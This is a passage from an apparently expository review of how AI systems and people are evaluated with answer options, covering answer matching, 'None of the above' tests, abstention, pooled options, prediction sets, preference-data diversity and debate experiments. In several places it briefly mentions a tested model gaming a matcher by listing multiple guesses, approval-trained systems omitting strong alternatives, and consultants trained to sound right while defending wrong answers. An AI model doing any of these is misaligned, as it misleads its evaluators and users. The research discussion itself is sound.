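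| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Most probable option, with no list shown | 0.07 |

A tiny matcher did much better than a judge hundreds of times its size, because comparing two answers is easier than solving the problem. The figure of 0.26 reflects both grading error and variation between attempts, since the multiple-choice result comes from a separate attempt at the question and a model can succeed on one attempt and fail on another even in the same format. But random variation alone would not explain why, in 85 percent of the disagreements, the model got credit on multiple choice and its open answer was wrong.

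The researchers then graded answers by hand on MMLU-Pro and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Software cannot mark either test by rule. Matching agreed with a human grader almost as well as a second human did, and the best matchers were within the range of human disagreement. Judges without a reference did worse, and multiple choice did worse still. In more than 80 percent of their errors, two strong judges, DeepSeek-V3 and o4-mini, accepted a wrong answer.

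Newer evidence also shows that judges are too generous without a reference answer. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), model judges decided which answers to reward during another model's training. At the default threshold, they accepted 62 to 87 percent of all answers and rewarded 18 to 55 percent of the wrong ones.

When Chandak and colleagues switched from multiple choice to answer matching, several open models fell in the rankings and some small commercial models rose. Scores on GPQA-Diamond dropped by more than 20 points, so a test that seemed nearly solved in 2025 could still separate models. Matching cost no more than multiple choice, because models wrote shorter answers when they had no options to work through.

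### What a matcher still depends on

Matching can be used only where there is a reference answer to match. Many exam questions make sense only with their options, and others have several right answers. Removing such questions cut the tests by more than half and left fewer questions on law, psychology and history. Matching also doesn't suit translations or summaries, which have no single right version. For some problems, checking an answer directly is easier than matching it. If the task is to draw a network with a certain property, software can test for the property more easily than it can decide whether the network has the same structure as the reference.

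The human graders also had the reference answers, since they could not have marked graduate-level questions in every subject from their own knowledge. Their agreement with the matchers therefore shows that both applied the answer key in the same way, but not that the key was right.

The matcher is a judge, so a model under test might learn to exploit it. Its instructions allow an answer to include correct possibilities beyond the reference, so listing several guesses is an obvious trick to try. Chandak and colleagues did not test vague or multiple answers. They suggest also reporting multiple-choice scores, because a model that does well only with a matcher would be suspect.

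Answer matching therefore helps most when someone already knows the answer. When people ask an AI system for help with a problem they can't solve, there is no reference answer, and a judge has to assess the candidates directly.

### Removing the right answer

A judge with no reference may also face a set in which every candidate is wrong. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested how models handle this by replacing the right option in MMLU questions with "None of the above". Accuracy for a version of Llama 3 8B fell from 63 percent on ordinary questions to about 28 percent on the altered ones. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 91 to 66 percent and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 90 to 60. The models scored about as well as usual when "None of the above" replaced a wrong option instead, so the presence of that option alone did not cause the drop.

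People also have trouble when the correct answer is missing from the options. Tam and colleagues cite an exam study in which students' average score fell from 61 to 42 percent when "None of the above" was the right answer. They compare this result with the lineup experiments in which witnesses picked someone even though the culprit was absent.

After the Llama model was trained on questions with a "None of the above" option, its accuracy rose from about 28 to 58 percent when that option was right, but fell from 64 to 55 percent when it was wrong. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from choosing the option more readily.

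These were models from 2025 or earlier. In the autumn of 2026, Kim and Jung ran a stricter test on newer ones (*Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*). They removed the right answer from 1,118 mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro and told the models to abstain if no listed option was valid. They also told the models that a right answer would score +4, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 0. To separate ignorance from a failure to reject the list, they separately analysed the questions that a model had answered correctly every time when the right option was present.

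| Model | Accuracy with the right answer listed | Picked a wrong option after its removal | Same, on questions it had always solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.3% | 11.6% | 10.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 20.7% | 19.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.2% | 9.9% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 97.5% | 14.4% | 12.8% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 78.1% | 52.2% | 45.5% |

Most of these models rejected most of the lists with no right answer, so the failure is less severe than the older figures suggest. But Claude Sonnet 5 still picked a wrong answer on about a fifth of the questions it could reliably solve.

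Under this scoring rule, picking an option gains points on average if it has more than a 20 percent chance of being right, because 4p − (1 − p) is positive when p exceeds 0.2. The researchers varied the penalty from 0.5 to 2 points for six models, and this hardly affected how often the models chose wrong options, although a larger penalty should make them more cautious. The prompt's wording mattered more. On questions it had always solved, Gemini 3 Flash picked a wrong option 31 percent of the time when the prompt mentioned only the penalty, and 9 percent when it said that the list might contain no valid option.

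Mathematics may also be an easy case, because a model can calculate the answer and see that it isn't listed. On questions from many subjects, GPT-5 mini picked a wrong option 42 percent of the time even when it had reliably solved the original question. Kim and Jung caution that the mathematics and mixed-subject sets differ in other ways, but Tam and colleagues also found smaller drops in mathematics than in subjects such as business ethics.

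### Abstaining for the wrong reason

A model that often abstains will do well on a test with no right answers, whether or not it detects that they are missing. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) therefore measured abstention with and without the right answer among the options. They wrote 194 questions from research papers about the Arctic. Each had four possible answers and the option "I abstain from answering". To remove the right answer, they replaced it with another distractor.

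OpenAI's Astra abstained on 74 percent of the questions with no right answer, but also on 63 percent of those that had one. When the right answer was present, GPT-5.6 Sol almost never abstained, while the three Claude models abstained 36 to 49 percent of the time. Removing the right answer raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average across eight models, and the increase was statistically clear for just two, Astra (11.1 points) and Claude Fable 5.1 (10.8 points).

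Wilcox and colleagues use the term "false abstention" for cases where a model declines to answer even though the right answer is listed. The label fits the test's scoring, but a model that has never encountered an obscure Arctic finding may have good reason to decline. The same ignorance would also keep it from noticing when the right answer is missing. With the mathematics results, this suggests that rejecting a list that lacks the right answer depends heavily on being able to work out the answer without the list.

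Models sometimes abstain even when a question has a definite answer. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) added the option "Unknown" to such questions. On two sets of true-or-false logic questions, accuracy fell by an average of 19.8 points across three models. GPT-5.4 nano did worst, falling from 62 to 23 percent on one set. On four sets of multiple-choice questions, adding the option usually lowered accuracy by less than 3 points and never by more than 4.2.

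The models chose the option almost as often when "Unknown" was replaced with an irrelevant word such as "Triangular" or "Cerulean". One model's explanation described "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty.

The researchers then repeated the questions on which the models had chosen "Unknown", this time without that option. The models were right about 66 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. If they knew some of the answers and guessed the rest, they knew about 32 percent, since 0.32 + 0.68/2 is 0.66. By this estimate, the models could have reliably answered about a third of the questions they had abstained on, and may have been uncertain about the rest.

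It is unclear why multiple-choice questions were less affected. Relabelling true, false and unknown as A, B and C changed little, so the lettering is not the reason. One possibility is that a model can simply pick the best of four substantive options, but has to decide whether a single statement has been established. "Unknown" is also a standard third answer in the logic tests that the true-or-false questions came from, so models may have learned to associate it with such questions.

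*Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) found that the same vision-language models sometimes chose "None of the above" when the right answer was present and often failed to choose it when the right answer was missing.

### Pooling the options of several questions

Answer pooling is a way to make a closed test harder without writing new questions. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) combines the options from several questions about the same passage, image or topic into one shuffled list. The model must assign a different option to each question. Five questions with four options each produce a list of 20.

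Guessing becomes almost hopeless. For five separate questions, the chance of guessing all the answers is (1/4)⁵, or about one in a thousand. With the pooled list, there are 20 options for the first question, 19 for the second and so on, so the chance is

1 / (20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16), or about one in 1.9 million.

The pool also makes it harder to answer by elimination, because each question now has 19 wrong options instead of three, and a distractor that is easy to rule out for one question may be the right answer to another. The table shows accuracy on QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages. All the models answered with their reasoning switched off or reduced where possible.

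| Model | Multiple choice | Pooled | Loss, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.5% | 92.3% | 3.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 91.6% | 87.3% | 4.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.7% | 69.0% | 13.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.6% | 56.2% | 20.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.1% | 58.3% | 14.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 71.2% | 47.4% | 23.8 |

Scores fell sharply for weak models but only slightly for strong ones. Gemma 3 12B, which trailed gpt-oss-120b by 3.5 points in multiple choice, overtook it.

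When the researchers filled the pool with right answers to unrelated questions, every model did at least as well as in ordinary multiple choice, so the longer prompt did not cause the loss. They call the loss in a normal pool the "elimination credit", meaning points that models had earned in the original format by ruling out bad options. The name slightly overstates the finding. If a model follows Luce's formula and gives the right answer a strength of 9 and three distractors a strength of 1 each, it is right 75 percent of the time. Adding 16 options of strength 0.25 lowers that to 9/16, or 56 percent, though the model never eliminated anything. The loss shows that plausible rivals matter, but it doesn't show how the model chose in the original format.

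A pool can also contain a second right answer by accident. Screening models flagged 7.5 percent of the QuALITY questions as having this problem. Excluding the affected groups raised the share of groups that Gemini 3.6 Flash answered entirely correctly from 52 to 56 percent, so ambiguity explains some of the difficulty.

The researchers also removed the correct answer from 40% of the questions and told the models to write "none" if no listed answer fitted. They compared this with ordinary multiple choice that included "none of these" as an option.

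| Model | Answered when the right answer was missing: pooled | Same: "none" listed | Declined when it was present: pooled | Same: "none" listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 16.7% | 10.3% | 20.3% | 18.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 27.8% | 12.0% | 14.4% | 27.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 87.7% | 44.0% | 2.6% | 13.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 99.3% | 52.2% | 0.0% | 10.9% |

Qwen3-32B almost never declined to answer in the pooled format, although the instructions allowed it. This was partly due to pooling and partly due to how the prompt offered the choice. In a multiple-choice version that mentioned "none" only in the instructions, the model answered 78 percent of the unanswerable questions, compared with 52 percent when "none" was one of the listed options. Listing "none" also led most models to decline more answerable questions. An abstention rate therefore means little without the exact format.

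### Replacing the letters

A simpler change is to replace the option labels with identical dashes, as Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) did in *ABCD*. The model wrote out its chosen answer in full, and a small program then found the listed option closest in meaning.

The researchers first demonstrated the problem with questions and answers made of random words, with one answer to each question arbitrarily marked as right. Each prompt began with five solved examples, and in most versions the right answer was always in the same position. Some models scored over 95 percent by following that pattern, compared with 25 percent by chance. When the options were marked with dashes and the models had to write out their answers, several models came close to chance, though others still scored about 50 percent. On real tests, this format reduced the variance in accuracy between option orders to about a third,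 with little loss of accuracy.

This makes letters and positions less useful but does little to prevent elimination, because the model is still shown every option and can rule out the absurd ones. It also can't reveal that the right answer is missing, since the program always maps the model's answer to a listed option. In *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025) go further and recommend tests in which models construct and explain their own answers. Where multiple choice remains useful, they recommend scoring rules that discourage guessing.

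### What a forced choice cannot reveal

A forced choice always produces a winner, even when every candidate is bad, and neither a large margin nor more judging reveals the problem. For example, if judges are asked which gas makes up most of the atmosphere and can choose only oxygen or carbon dioxide, a hundred of them might agree on oxygen even though the correct answer, nitrogen, isn't on the list.

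*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) states that if all the candidates are wrong on the same share β of questions, no method of selecting among them can be right on more than 1 − β. When Chen asked the GPQA-Diamond questions in the open format, all the models were wrong on the same 12.7 percent, so even a perfect judge of their answers could score at most 87.3 percent. The ordinary multiple-choice version hides this limit because the exam writer has put the right answer on every list.

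Allowing the judge to reject the whole set can help, but only if rejections are more common when the right answer is missing. Let m be the judge's rejection rate when it is missing, h the rate when it is present, and w the share of sets that lack it. When the judge rejects a set, the probability that the right answer really is missing is

wm / (wm + (1 − w)h).

In a forced choice, m and h are both zero, so the verdict provides no information about whether the right answer is missing. If half of the sets lack a right answer, Astra's rates on the Arctic questions imply that 0.741/(0.741 + 0.630), or 54 percent, of its rejections are correct, barely above the 50 percent base rate. The figure is 83 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash on questions about a passage it could read, with "none of these" listed. If only one set in ten lacks a right answer, Gemini's figure falls to 36 percent, and most of its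 rejections would be mistakes.

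## People choosing from options that a machine supplied

A person who has to choose from a list without the right answer will be wrong. But a short list can also leave out wrong answers that the person would otherwise have picked. When a machine draws up the list, its effect on accuracy depends on which happens more often, and researchers can count both if they know the right answers. Questions about what people want have no answer key, so people might not notice if a machine omits the answer that many of them would have preferred.

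### Prediction sets and coverage

A prediction set is a list of answers that a model rates as plausible for one case, such as three of sixteen possible labels for a photograph. Coverage is how often such lists contain the right answer. A method called conformal prediction lets the designer choose the coverage in advance. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, apply this method to a classifier, a model that gives each possible label a probability.

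The designer first runs the classifier on a sample of cases with known answers and notes the probability it gave to each right answer. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez used 120 images. For 95 percent coverage, the designer sorts the 120 probabilities from highest to lowest and takes the 115th as the cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.08, the system lists every label with at least that probability for each new image. The list may have one label for a clear photograph and five for a confusing one. Higher coverage requires a lower cutoff and therefore longer lists.

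The coverage figure holds only on average, and only if the new cases resemble the sample. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, warn that people often misread it as applying to the list in front of them. If four-fifths of the images are easy and their lists have 99 percent coverage, the lists for the hard images could have only 79 percent coverage and the average would still be 95 percent. The list also doesn't show which answer is most likely to be right.

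### What a shorter list gains and loses

Suppose people must choose from the set. Let c be its coverage and a the share of right choices when the right answer is listed. Then

accuracy = c × a,

so accuracy can never exceed coverage. In the image study, people were right 76 percent of the time without help. With 95 percent coverage, they would do better only if they chose correctly from more than 80 percent of the lists that contained the right answer.

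The same condition can be written in terms of errors removed and right answers lost. Here is an invented example with 1,000 images and the same two percentages:

| | Person right without help | Person wrong without help |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer in the set | 730 | 220 |
| Right answer excluded | 30 | 20 |

The system makes people mislabel 30 images that they would have labelled correctly on their own. To raise accuracy, it has to correct more than 30 of the 220 mistakes in the top row. If it corrects 130, people get 860 images right instead of 760, but they still get those 30 wrong.

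*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) calls such losses counterfactual harm. The harm rate in the example is 3 percent, assuming that shortening a list never leads a person away from a right answer that is still on it. Nobody can check this assumption directly, because the same person can't see the same image for the first time twice.

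A weaker assumption, which experiments can test, is that people on average do at least as well with a shorter list that still contains the right answer. Some people may do worse, as long as at least as many do better. In the example, people would get at most 220 of the 950 images in the top row wrong with the system, because that is how many they get wrong without it. Even if they could have labelled all 220 correctly alone, the harm rate would be at most 3 + 22, or 25 percent. The range from 3 to 25 percent is wide, so a designer who needs a firm limit on harm may have to accept much longer lists.

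Straitouri and colleagues analyzed choices people made in two earlier studies and found a trade-off between accuracy and harm. A hospital might reasonably prefer a less accurate system that rarely prevents a doctor from making a correct choice.

### Confined to the set or free to leave it

One way to reduce this harm is to let people choose an answer outside the set. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez tested this with 2,751 people, who made 194,407 choices about 1,200 images in 16 categories. The strict version required people to choose a label from the set, while the lenient version also let them choose "Other" and name a different label.

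People did better in the strict version at every competitive coverage level. "Other" lets a person recover an excluded answer, but it also lets them reject a list that contains the right one. With high coverage, most lists contain the right answer, so most rejections can be mistakes, as with the models that could answer "none of these". Even when a person is right to reject the list, they still have to name the right label.

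The classifier was right 84.8 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for people alone. A designer can match the classifier by listing only its top answer, or match unaided people by listing every label. The best setting should therefore be at least as accurate on average as the better of the two. For the same reason, a gain over unaided people is easy to achieve when the classifier is more accurate than they are.

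Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, ran a trial in which the sets were only advice. They preregistered their main comparisons and randomly assigned 450 people to one of three tasks: recognising objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, naming the emotion in an online comment, or deciding what kind of thing a name refers to. For each task, one group had no help, another saw the model's top three answers, and a third saw sets whose size varied with the model's uncertainty. Both kinds of list had about the same coverage, which the researchers told people.

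| Task | Coverage of the variable sets | Answers chosen from them | Average size | Model's accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 94% | 95% | 1.7 | 83% |
| Emotions | 92% | 92% | 2.5 | 67% |
| Names | 98% | 99% | 1.8 | 91% |

The variable sets improved accuracy on all three tasks over both no help and the fixed lists of three. Longer lists were less useful, even with the same target coverage. When Cresswell and colleagues raised the average size of the emotion sets from 2.49 to 2.77, accuracy fell from 59.1 to 56.9 percent.

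People chose from the sets about as often as the stated coverage, but this match is only between averages. It doesn't show that people knew when to trust the sets, because they may not have rejected those that lacked the right answer. On the emotion task, 92 percent of choices came from the set and only 59 percent were right, so at least 33 percent of all choices were wrong answers from the set. Missing answers could account for at most 8 percent.

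The model alone was also more accurate than people who had its help on the emotion and name tasks. On the object task, people did better than the model, but its help tended to lower their accuracy on the kinds of object it recognised poorly, such as bandages and batteries.

Hullman and colleagues caution against using any single experiment to choose a coverage level for people in general, because people use the lists differently. In one earlier study, some participants decided on a label and then checked whether it was listed, while others used the list to limit what they considered. When the list omits an answer, people who start from the list may never think of it, while those who decide first may notice that it is missing.

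They also point out that people often keep the final decision because they have information the model lacks. A doctor who has spoken to a patient may have a good reason to reject every option in the set. Accuracy also counts every mistake equally, although missing a melanoma is worse than testing for one unnecessarily. The image tasks had neither complication, which makes them a favourable case for restricting people to the set.

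### A wildfire game

*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, October 2025) extended the strict approach to a series of connected decisions. In the study, 1,600 people each played ten rounds of a game about a forest fire on a grid of 100 tiles. At each step the player puts out one burning tile, and the fire then spreads at random to some of the healthy tiles next to those still burning. The score is the number of healthy tiles left at the end.

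An AI agent trained on the game estimated the value of putting out each burning tile. The system scaled these values from 0 to 1 and let the player choose only tiles whose value was close to the best one. A parameter controlled how close the value had to be. At 0 the player could in effect only follow the agent, and at 1 the player could choose any burning tile. The most successful settings were around 0.1.

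With the best setting, players' average reward was 29.65 percent higher than unaided players' and 2.31 percent higher than the agent's. The reward subtracts a point for each tile that catches fire, so these percentages are best read as reductions in tiles lost. By these figures, the agent lost about 72 tiles for every 100 that unaided players lost, and players with the system lost about 70. Letting the agent play alone would therefore have achieved most of the improvement.

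The remaining gain is small, but it means people could sometimes improve on the agent's first choice when they had only good moves to choose from. Picking the best of dozens of settings after seeing the results probably exaggerates the gain somewhat, although several settings beat the agent. Straitouri and colleagues also acknowledge that a single toy game is weak evidence about real decisions. In the game, unlike in image labelling, leaving out the best option may do little harm, because the second-best may be nearly as good.

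None of these machines was rewarded for having its options chosen. The classifiers learned from labelled data and the wildfire agent from the state of the forest, and the researchers could tune the lists by checking people's results against right answers or final scores. Training that rewards a system for users' approval could favour lists that omit a strong alternative to the system's top answer, and people limited to those lists could not choose the missing option. These studies did not test that situation, and their method of guaranteeing coverage requires a sample of similar cases with known answers.

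### When similar models write the options

For questions of preference, coverage can mean how often a list contains the kind of answer a person would most like. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) measured something close to this in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. Their project produced Community Alignment, a public collection of preferences first released in 2025.

The study began with a survey of 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests to a chatbot, such as one for travel advice, and chose among four answers. Three were selected by hand, one balanced and two expressing opposite values. The fourth was the ordinary answer of the model Llama 3.3 70B.

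Most of the requests tested one of two contrasts that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel found in surveys of values around the world. Traditional values emphasise religion and established beliefs, while secular-rational values emphasise reason and social change. Survival values emphasise economic and physical security, while self-expression values emphasise individual autonomy. Zhang and colleagues scored each chosen answer 0 if it was traditional or survival, 0.5 if it was balanced, and 1 if it was secular-rational or self-expression, then averaged each person's scores on each contrast.

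In every country, people's averages centred on "balanced" but spread in all directions. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same requests freely and used GPT-4o to classify the answers. In English, nearly all the models' averages fell on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Only 41 percent of people scored in the region the models covered.

The comparison somewhat exaggerates how much more people vary than models do. Each person's averages are based on about 14 relevant requests, divided between the two contrasts, while each model's are based on all the relevant requests, so chance spreads people's scores more widely. But chance can't explain why the models all lean the same way. The survey may understate how much people differ, because every set included a balanced answer between two opposites, and people often favour a middle option.

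The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values. But nearly all existing preference data is in English, so the English results matter most for that data.

### Why more choices don't reveal the missing preference

Developers usually draw the candidate answers for preference data independently from one or more models. Zhang and colleagues examined sets of four answers drawn this way and found that, on average across the models, 15 percent of sets contained at least one traditional answer and 30 percent contained at least one survival answer.

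Suppose someone writes to a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some users would like an answer that draws on their faith, and others would like a secular one. If all four candidate answers are secular, a religious annotator has to choose on other grounds, perhaps warmth or length. Both groups may then choose the same answer, and the data will look as if they had the same values.

Hiring more annotators only measures the preferences among those four answers more precisely. The Bradley-Terry formula can't estimate a preference between a religious and a secular answer either, because it is fitted to comparisons and the data contain none between the two. Zhang and colleagues compare this to offering an apple or a banana to someone who wants a mamey, a tropical fruit.

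Drawing more answers in the same way is an inefficient remedy. If each answer independently had the same chance p of being traditional, the chance of at least one in a set of four would be

1 − (1 − p)⁴.

For this to equal 15 percent, p must be about 4 percent. An annotator would then need to read about 23 answers to have a 60 percent chance of seeing a traditional one. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, did not reliably help, because a model can express the same values in many different words.

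### Asking for answers that differ

The models could write traditional answers but seldom did so by default. Zhang and colleagues therefore propose negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of answer makes similar answers less likely to appear in the same set. Their version needs only a prompt that tells one model to write all the candidates together and doesn't specify which values to include: "Generate four responses that represent diverse values."

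| How the four answers were produced | Sets with a traditional answer | Sets with a survival answer |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 15% | 30% |
| Together, with a request for diverse values | 60% | 53% |

To test whether this changes what a model can learn, the researchers used requests from PRISM, an earlier preference dataset that they consider the most diverse public one. They prepared three sets of candidate answers: independent answers from one Llama model, the original independent answers from 21 models, and negatively correlated answers from the same Llama model. A judge model simulated annotators who consistently favoured one of the four values.

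They then tried to teach these preferences to two Llama models, by putting examples in the prompt and by three kinds of further training. An adapted model won a comparison if its answer expressed the chosen value more than the original model's did. Models further trained on choices among independent answers, even answers from 21 models, won close to half of the comparisons, as they would by chance. Those trained on choices among negatively correlated answers won about 70 to 90 percent.

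The method also made it easier to learn secular-rational and self-expression preferences, which the ordinary answers already expressed. If all the candidates are secular, choosing one doesn't show whether a person prefers secular answers. Learning a preference in either direction requires candidates that differ on that value.

The experiment shows that the preferences became learnable, but not that real users would like the results. The same judge model chose the training answers and graded the outcome. It agreed with hand labels 86 percent of the time on one contrast and 78 percent on the other. Zhang and colleagues argue that this doesn't affect the comparison between sampling methods, since they all used the same judge. That is fair, but an answer written to represent a value might be a caricature that is easy for a judge to recognise and unappealing to people who hold that value.

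The method also depends on what the model is prompted to vary. A prompt for diverse values may still produce four answers with the same length or the same factual mistake. In the new sets, 40 percent still had no traditional answer.

Community Alignment applies the method to real annotators. It contains 233,319 comparisons, two-thirds of them in languages other than English, by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Each conversation began with three negatively correlated answers and one ordinary Llama answer. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 requests, so researchers can see how people disagree about the same set, whereas in PRISM only one person judged each request.

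### A pull towards the middle

A more varied set might not lead to more varied choices. In *Central Tendency Bias in Human Selection of AI-Generated Design Variations*, Chen and Jiao (2026) showed 50 people grids of eight posters and asked which they liked most. They placed each theme's posters on a scale from −3 (very plain) to +3 (very busy). The varied sets covered the whole scale, while the similar sets stayed between −1 and +1.

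People chose one of two designated centre posters 56 percent of the time from the varied sets and 34 percent of the time from the similar ones. Random choice would give 25 percent. Chen and Jiao suggest that people who see many images at once form an impression of the average and tend to choose images close to it. They acknowledge that the results would also fit the compromise effect, in which people avoid extremes.

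The comparison between the similar and varied sets is weaker than it looks. The similar sets contained four posters at the centre position, but the researchers counted choices of only two. If the other two were as popular as those two, people chose a centre poster 68 percent of the time from the similar sets, more than from the varied ones. The lower figure reported for the similar sets may reflect near-duplicates splitting the choices, as clones do, rather than a weaker tendency to choose the middle.

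The 56 percent figure for the varied sets doesn't have this problem, but people may simply like posters that are neither bare nor crowded. To show that position in the set matters, an experimenter would have to put the same poster in the middle of one set and at the end of another, as Simonson did with televisions. Despite the paper's title, Chen and Jiao made the posters by hand to control their variety, so the study is only indirect evidence about how people choose among AI-generated images.

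When a set contains two opposite answers and a mild one, the mild one could attract choices from people who would have preferred either opposite in a direct comparison. This effect, if it is real, would complicate negatively correlated sampling. Varying which answers appear together would help show whether it occurs.

### Preferences formed while answering

Adding the missing answers helps only if annotators already have a preference to record. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that they often don't. They draw on decades of research in which people answered survey questions they had no opinion about, or formed a preference on the spot from whatever the question brought to mind. On this view, the candidate set partly creates the preference it is used to measure.

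People sometimes give different scores to the same or similar material when they rate it more than once. PRISM includes 683 pairs of near-identical items in which the same person rated both. In 20 percent of these pairs, the two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 once and 54 another time.

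Ghafouri and colleagues interpret these two cases differently. They treat the first as a sign that people have no preference, because a greeting gives them little to have a preference about. The second answer could seem either fair or evasive, so its rating may depend on which impression comes first. They put 57 percent of 44 inconsistent ratings of identical material in the first category and 32 percent in the second. These shares depend on the researchers' reading of the content and cover only ratings that changed by at least 15 points.

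They also studied PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful a request is. On pairs of requests with the same meaning, 17 percent of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

The less consistent half of the annotators rated requests as 13 points less harmful on average than the other half did, and removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is not just noise that averages out. But the results don't show that the consistent annotators were right. Someone who gives nearly every request 100 will be very consistent, so part of the link between consistency and severity may come from annotators who mostly give scores at the ends of the scale.

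The standard reply is that an unstable preference can still be useful data. An annotator who chooses answer A over B in 75 percent of contexts has a weak preference for A, with log-odds of about 1.1 nats. A reward model can represent this preference without assuming the annotator had a fixed opinion beforehand. Many comparisons are also easier than an abstract survey question, because one answer is plainly better.

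Ghafouri and colleagues accept this reply when the variation comes from weighing legitimate considerations differently, but not when the annotator has no preference or the choice follows something irrelevant, such as wording or order. Suppose the annotator chooses A over B 75 percent of the time beside one set of alternatives and 45 percent beside another. If both sets are equally common in the data, the average is 60 percent, but a different mixture could put B ahead. The average therefore depends partly on how often the option writer supplies each set.

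Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, show that the way researchers ask for a preference can change the answer even when people's goals stay the same. Participants compared short routes in a driving game whose rules fixed the value of every coin, move and destination. One route might have earned more points so far while the other reflected better decisions. Training people to judge by one of these standards strongly changed which routes they preferred. Changing only the question also affected preferences, though not in every setting. Because participants were judging moves in a game, the size of the effect may not carry over to chatbot answers.

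Most preference datasets can't show how much a recorded choice depends on the other answers offered, because the same person rarely judges the same answer twice. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating a small share of the items, which would cost far less than repeating them all. If developers also varied the other answers in the repeats, they could separate an annotator's ordinary inconsistency from the influence of the alternatives.

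## Debate experiments: where the competing answers come from

Annotators who compare chatbot answers usually choose without hearing a case for any of them. In a debate, each answer has an advocate who can show the judge evidence for it and point out flaws in its rival. Good advocates might make up for a badly written list of answers, but the answers they defend still have to be chosen. In the main experiments, they were chosen by an exam writer, a random draw, the researchers or the debating model itself, depending on the study.

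### Debate, consultancy and the choice of sides

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. In most versions, two equally capable AI systems argue for a fixed number of rounds, and each tries to win the judge's verdict. The proposal assumes that refuting a lie is easier than lying convincingly. If so, a system that trains by debating will learn to tell the truth, because its opponent would expose any lie.

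*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy, which removes the opponent, as a baseline for debate. One consultant argues for an answer, the judge asks questions, and the judge then chooses between that answer and an alternative that nobody has defended. The experimenters tell the consultant to defend the wrong answer half the time. This imitates the worst case of training on human feedback, where annotators cannot tell true answers from false ones and the model learns only to sound right. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, point out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is also taking part in a consultancy.

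With assigned roles, the experimenter tells each system which answer to defend. With open roles, one system selects which answer to defend, and in most versions of debate its opponent must defend the other. The experimenter therefore chooses both which answers the judge will see and who defends each one before the debate begins.

### How the wrong answer limits what debate can add

Suppose an exam question has one right answer and three distractors. A judge knows enough to rule out two of the distractors but cannot tell the third from the truth. Most debates have two sides, so the researcher has to drop two of the distractors. If the researcher keeps one at random, the judge is certain to be right two times in three and otherwise guesses. Before anyone argues, the expected accuracy is

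(1 + 1 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.83.

If the researcher keeps the hardest distractor, the judge is right 50 percent of the time without debate. Debate can therefore raise accuracy by at most 17 percentage points with the random distractor and 50 with the hardest one. The table also includes two invented debates.

| | Random distractor | Hardest distractor |
|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 83% | 50% |
| Debate raises accuracy to 90% against the hard distractor and leaves the easy ones alone | 97% | 90% |
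| Debate brings accuracy to 80% against every distractor | 80% | 80% |

In the middle row, debate raises accuracy by 13 points with one pairing and 40 with the other, although the arguments are equally good. Both gains are 80 percent of the possible improvement, so dividing by the room available removes the difference. In the bottom row, a skilled advocate also raises some doubt about answers the judge would have gotten right alone. Debate then lowers accuracy by 3 points with a random distractor and raises it by 30 with the hardest, and rescaling can't reconcile the two results. A researcher who used the random distractor would report that debate harms judges, while one who used the hardest would report that it helps them a great deal.

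### The most tempting wrong answer

Michael and colleagues chose the hardest distractor on purpose. They took their questions from QuALITY, a set of four-option questions about long passages, and kept only those that most readers had answered wrongly after 45 seconds with the story and that every reader had answered correctly with unlimited time. The readers with unlimited time had also marked the wrong option they considered the best distractor. Michael and colleagues paired the right answer with the distractor marked most often.

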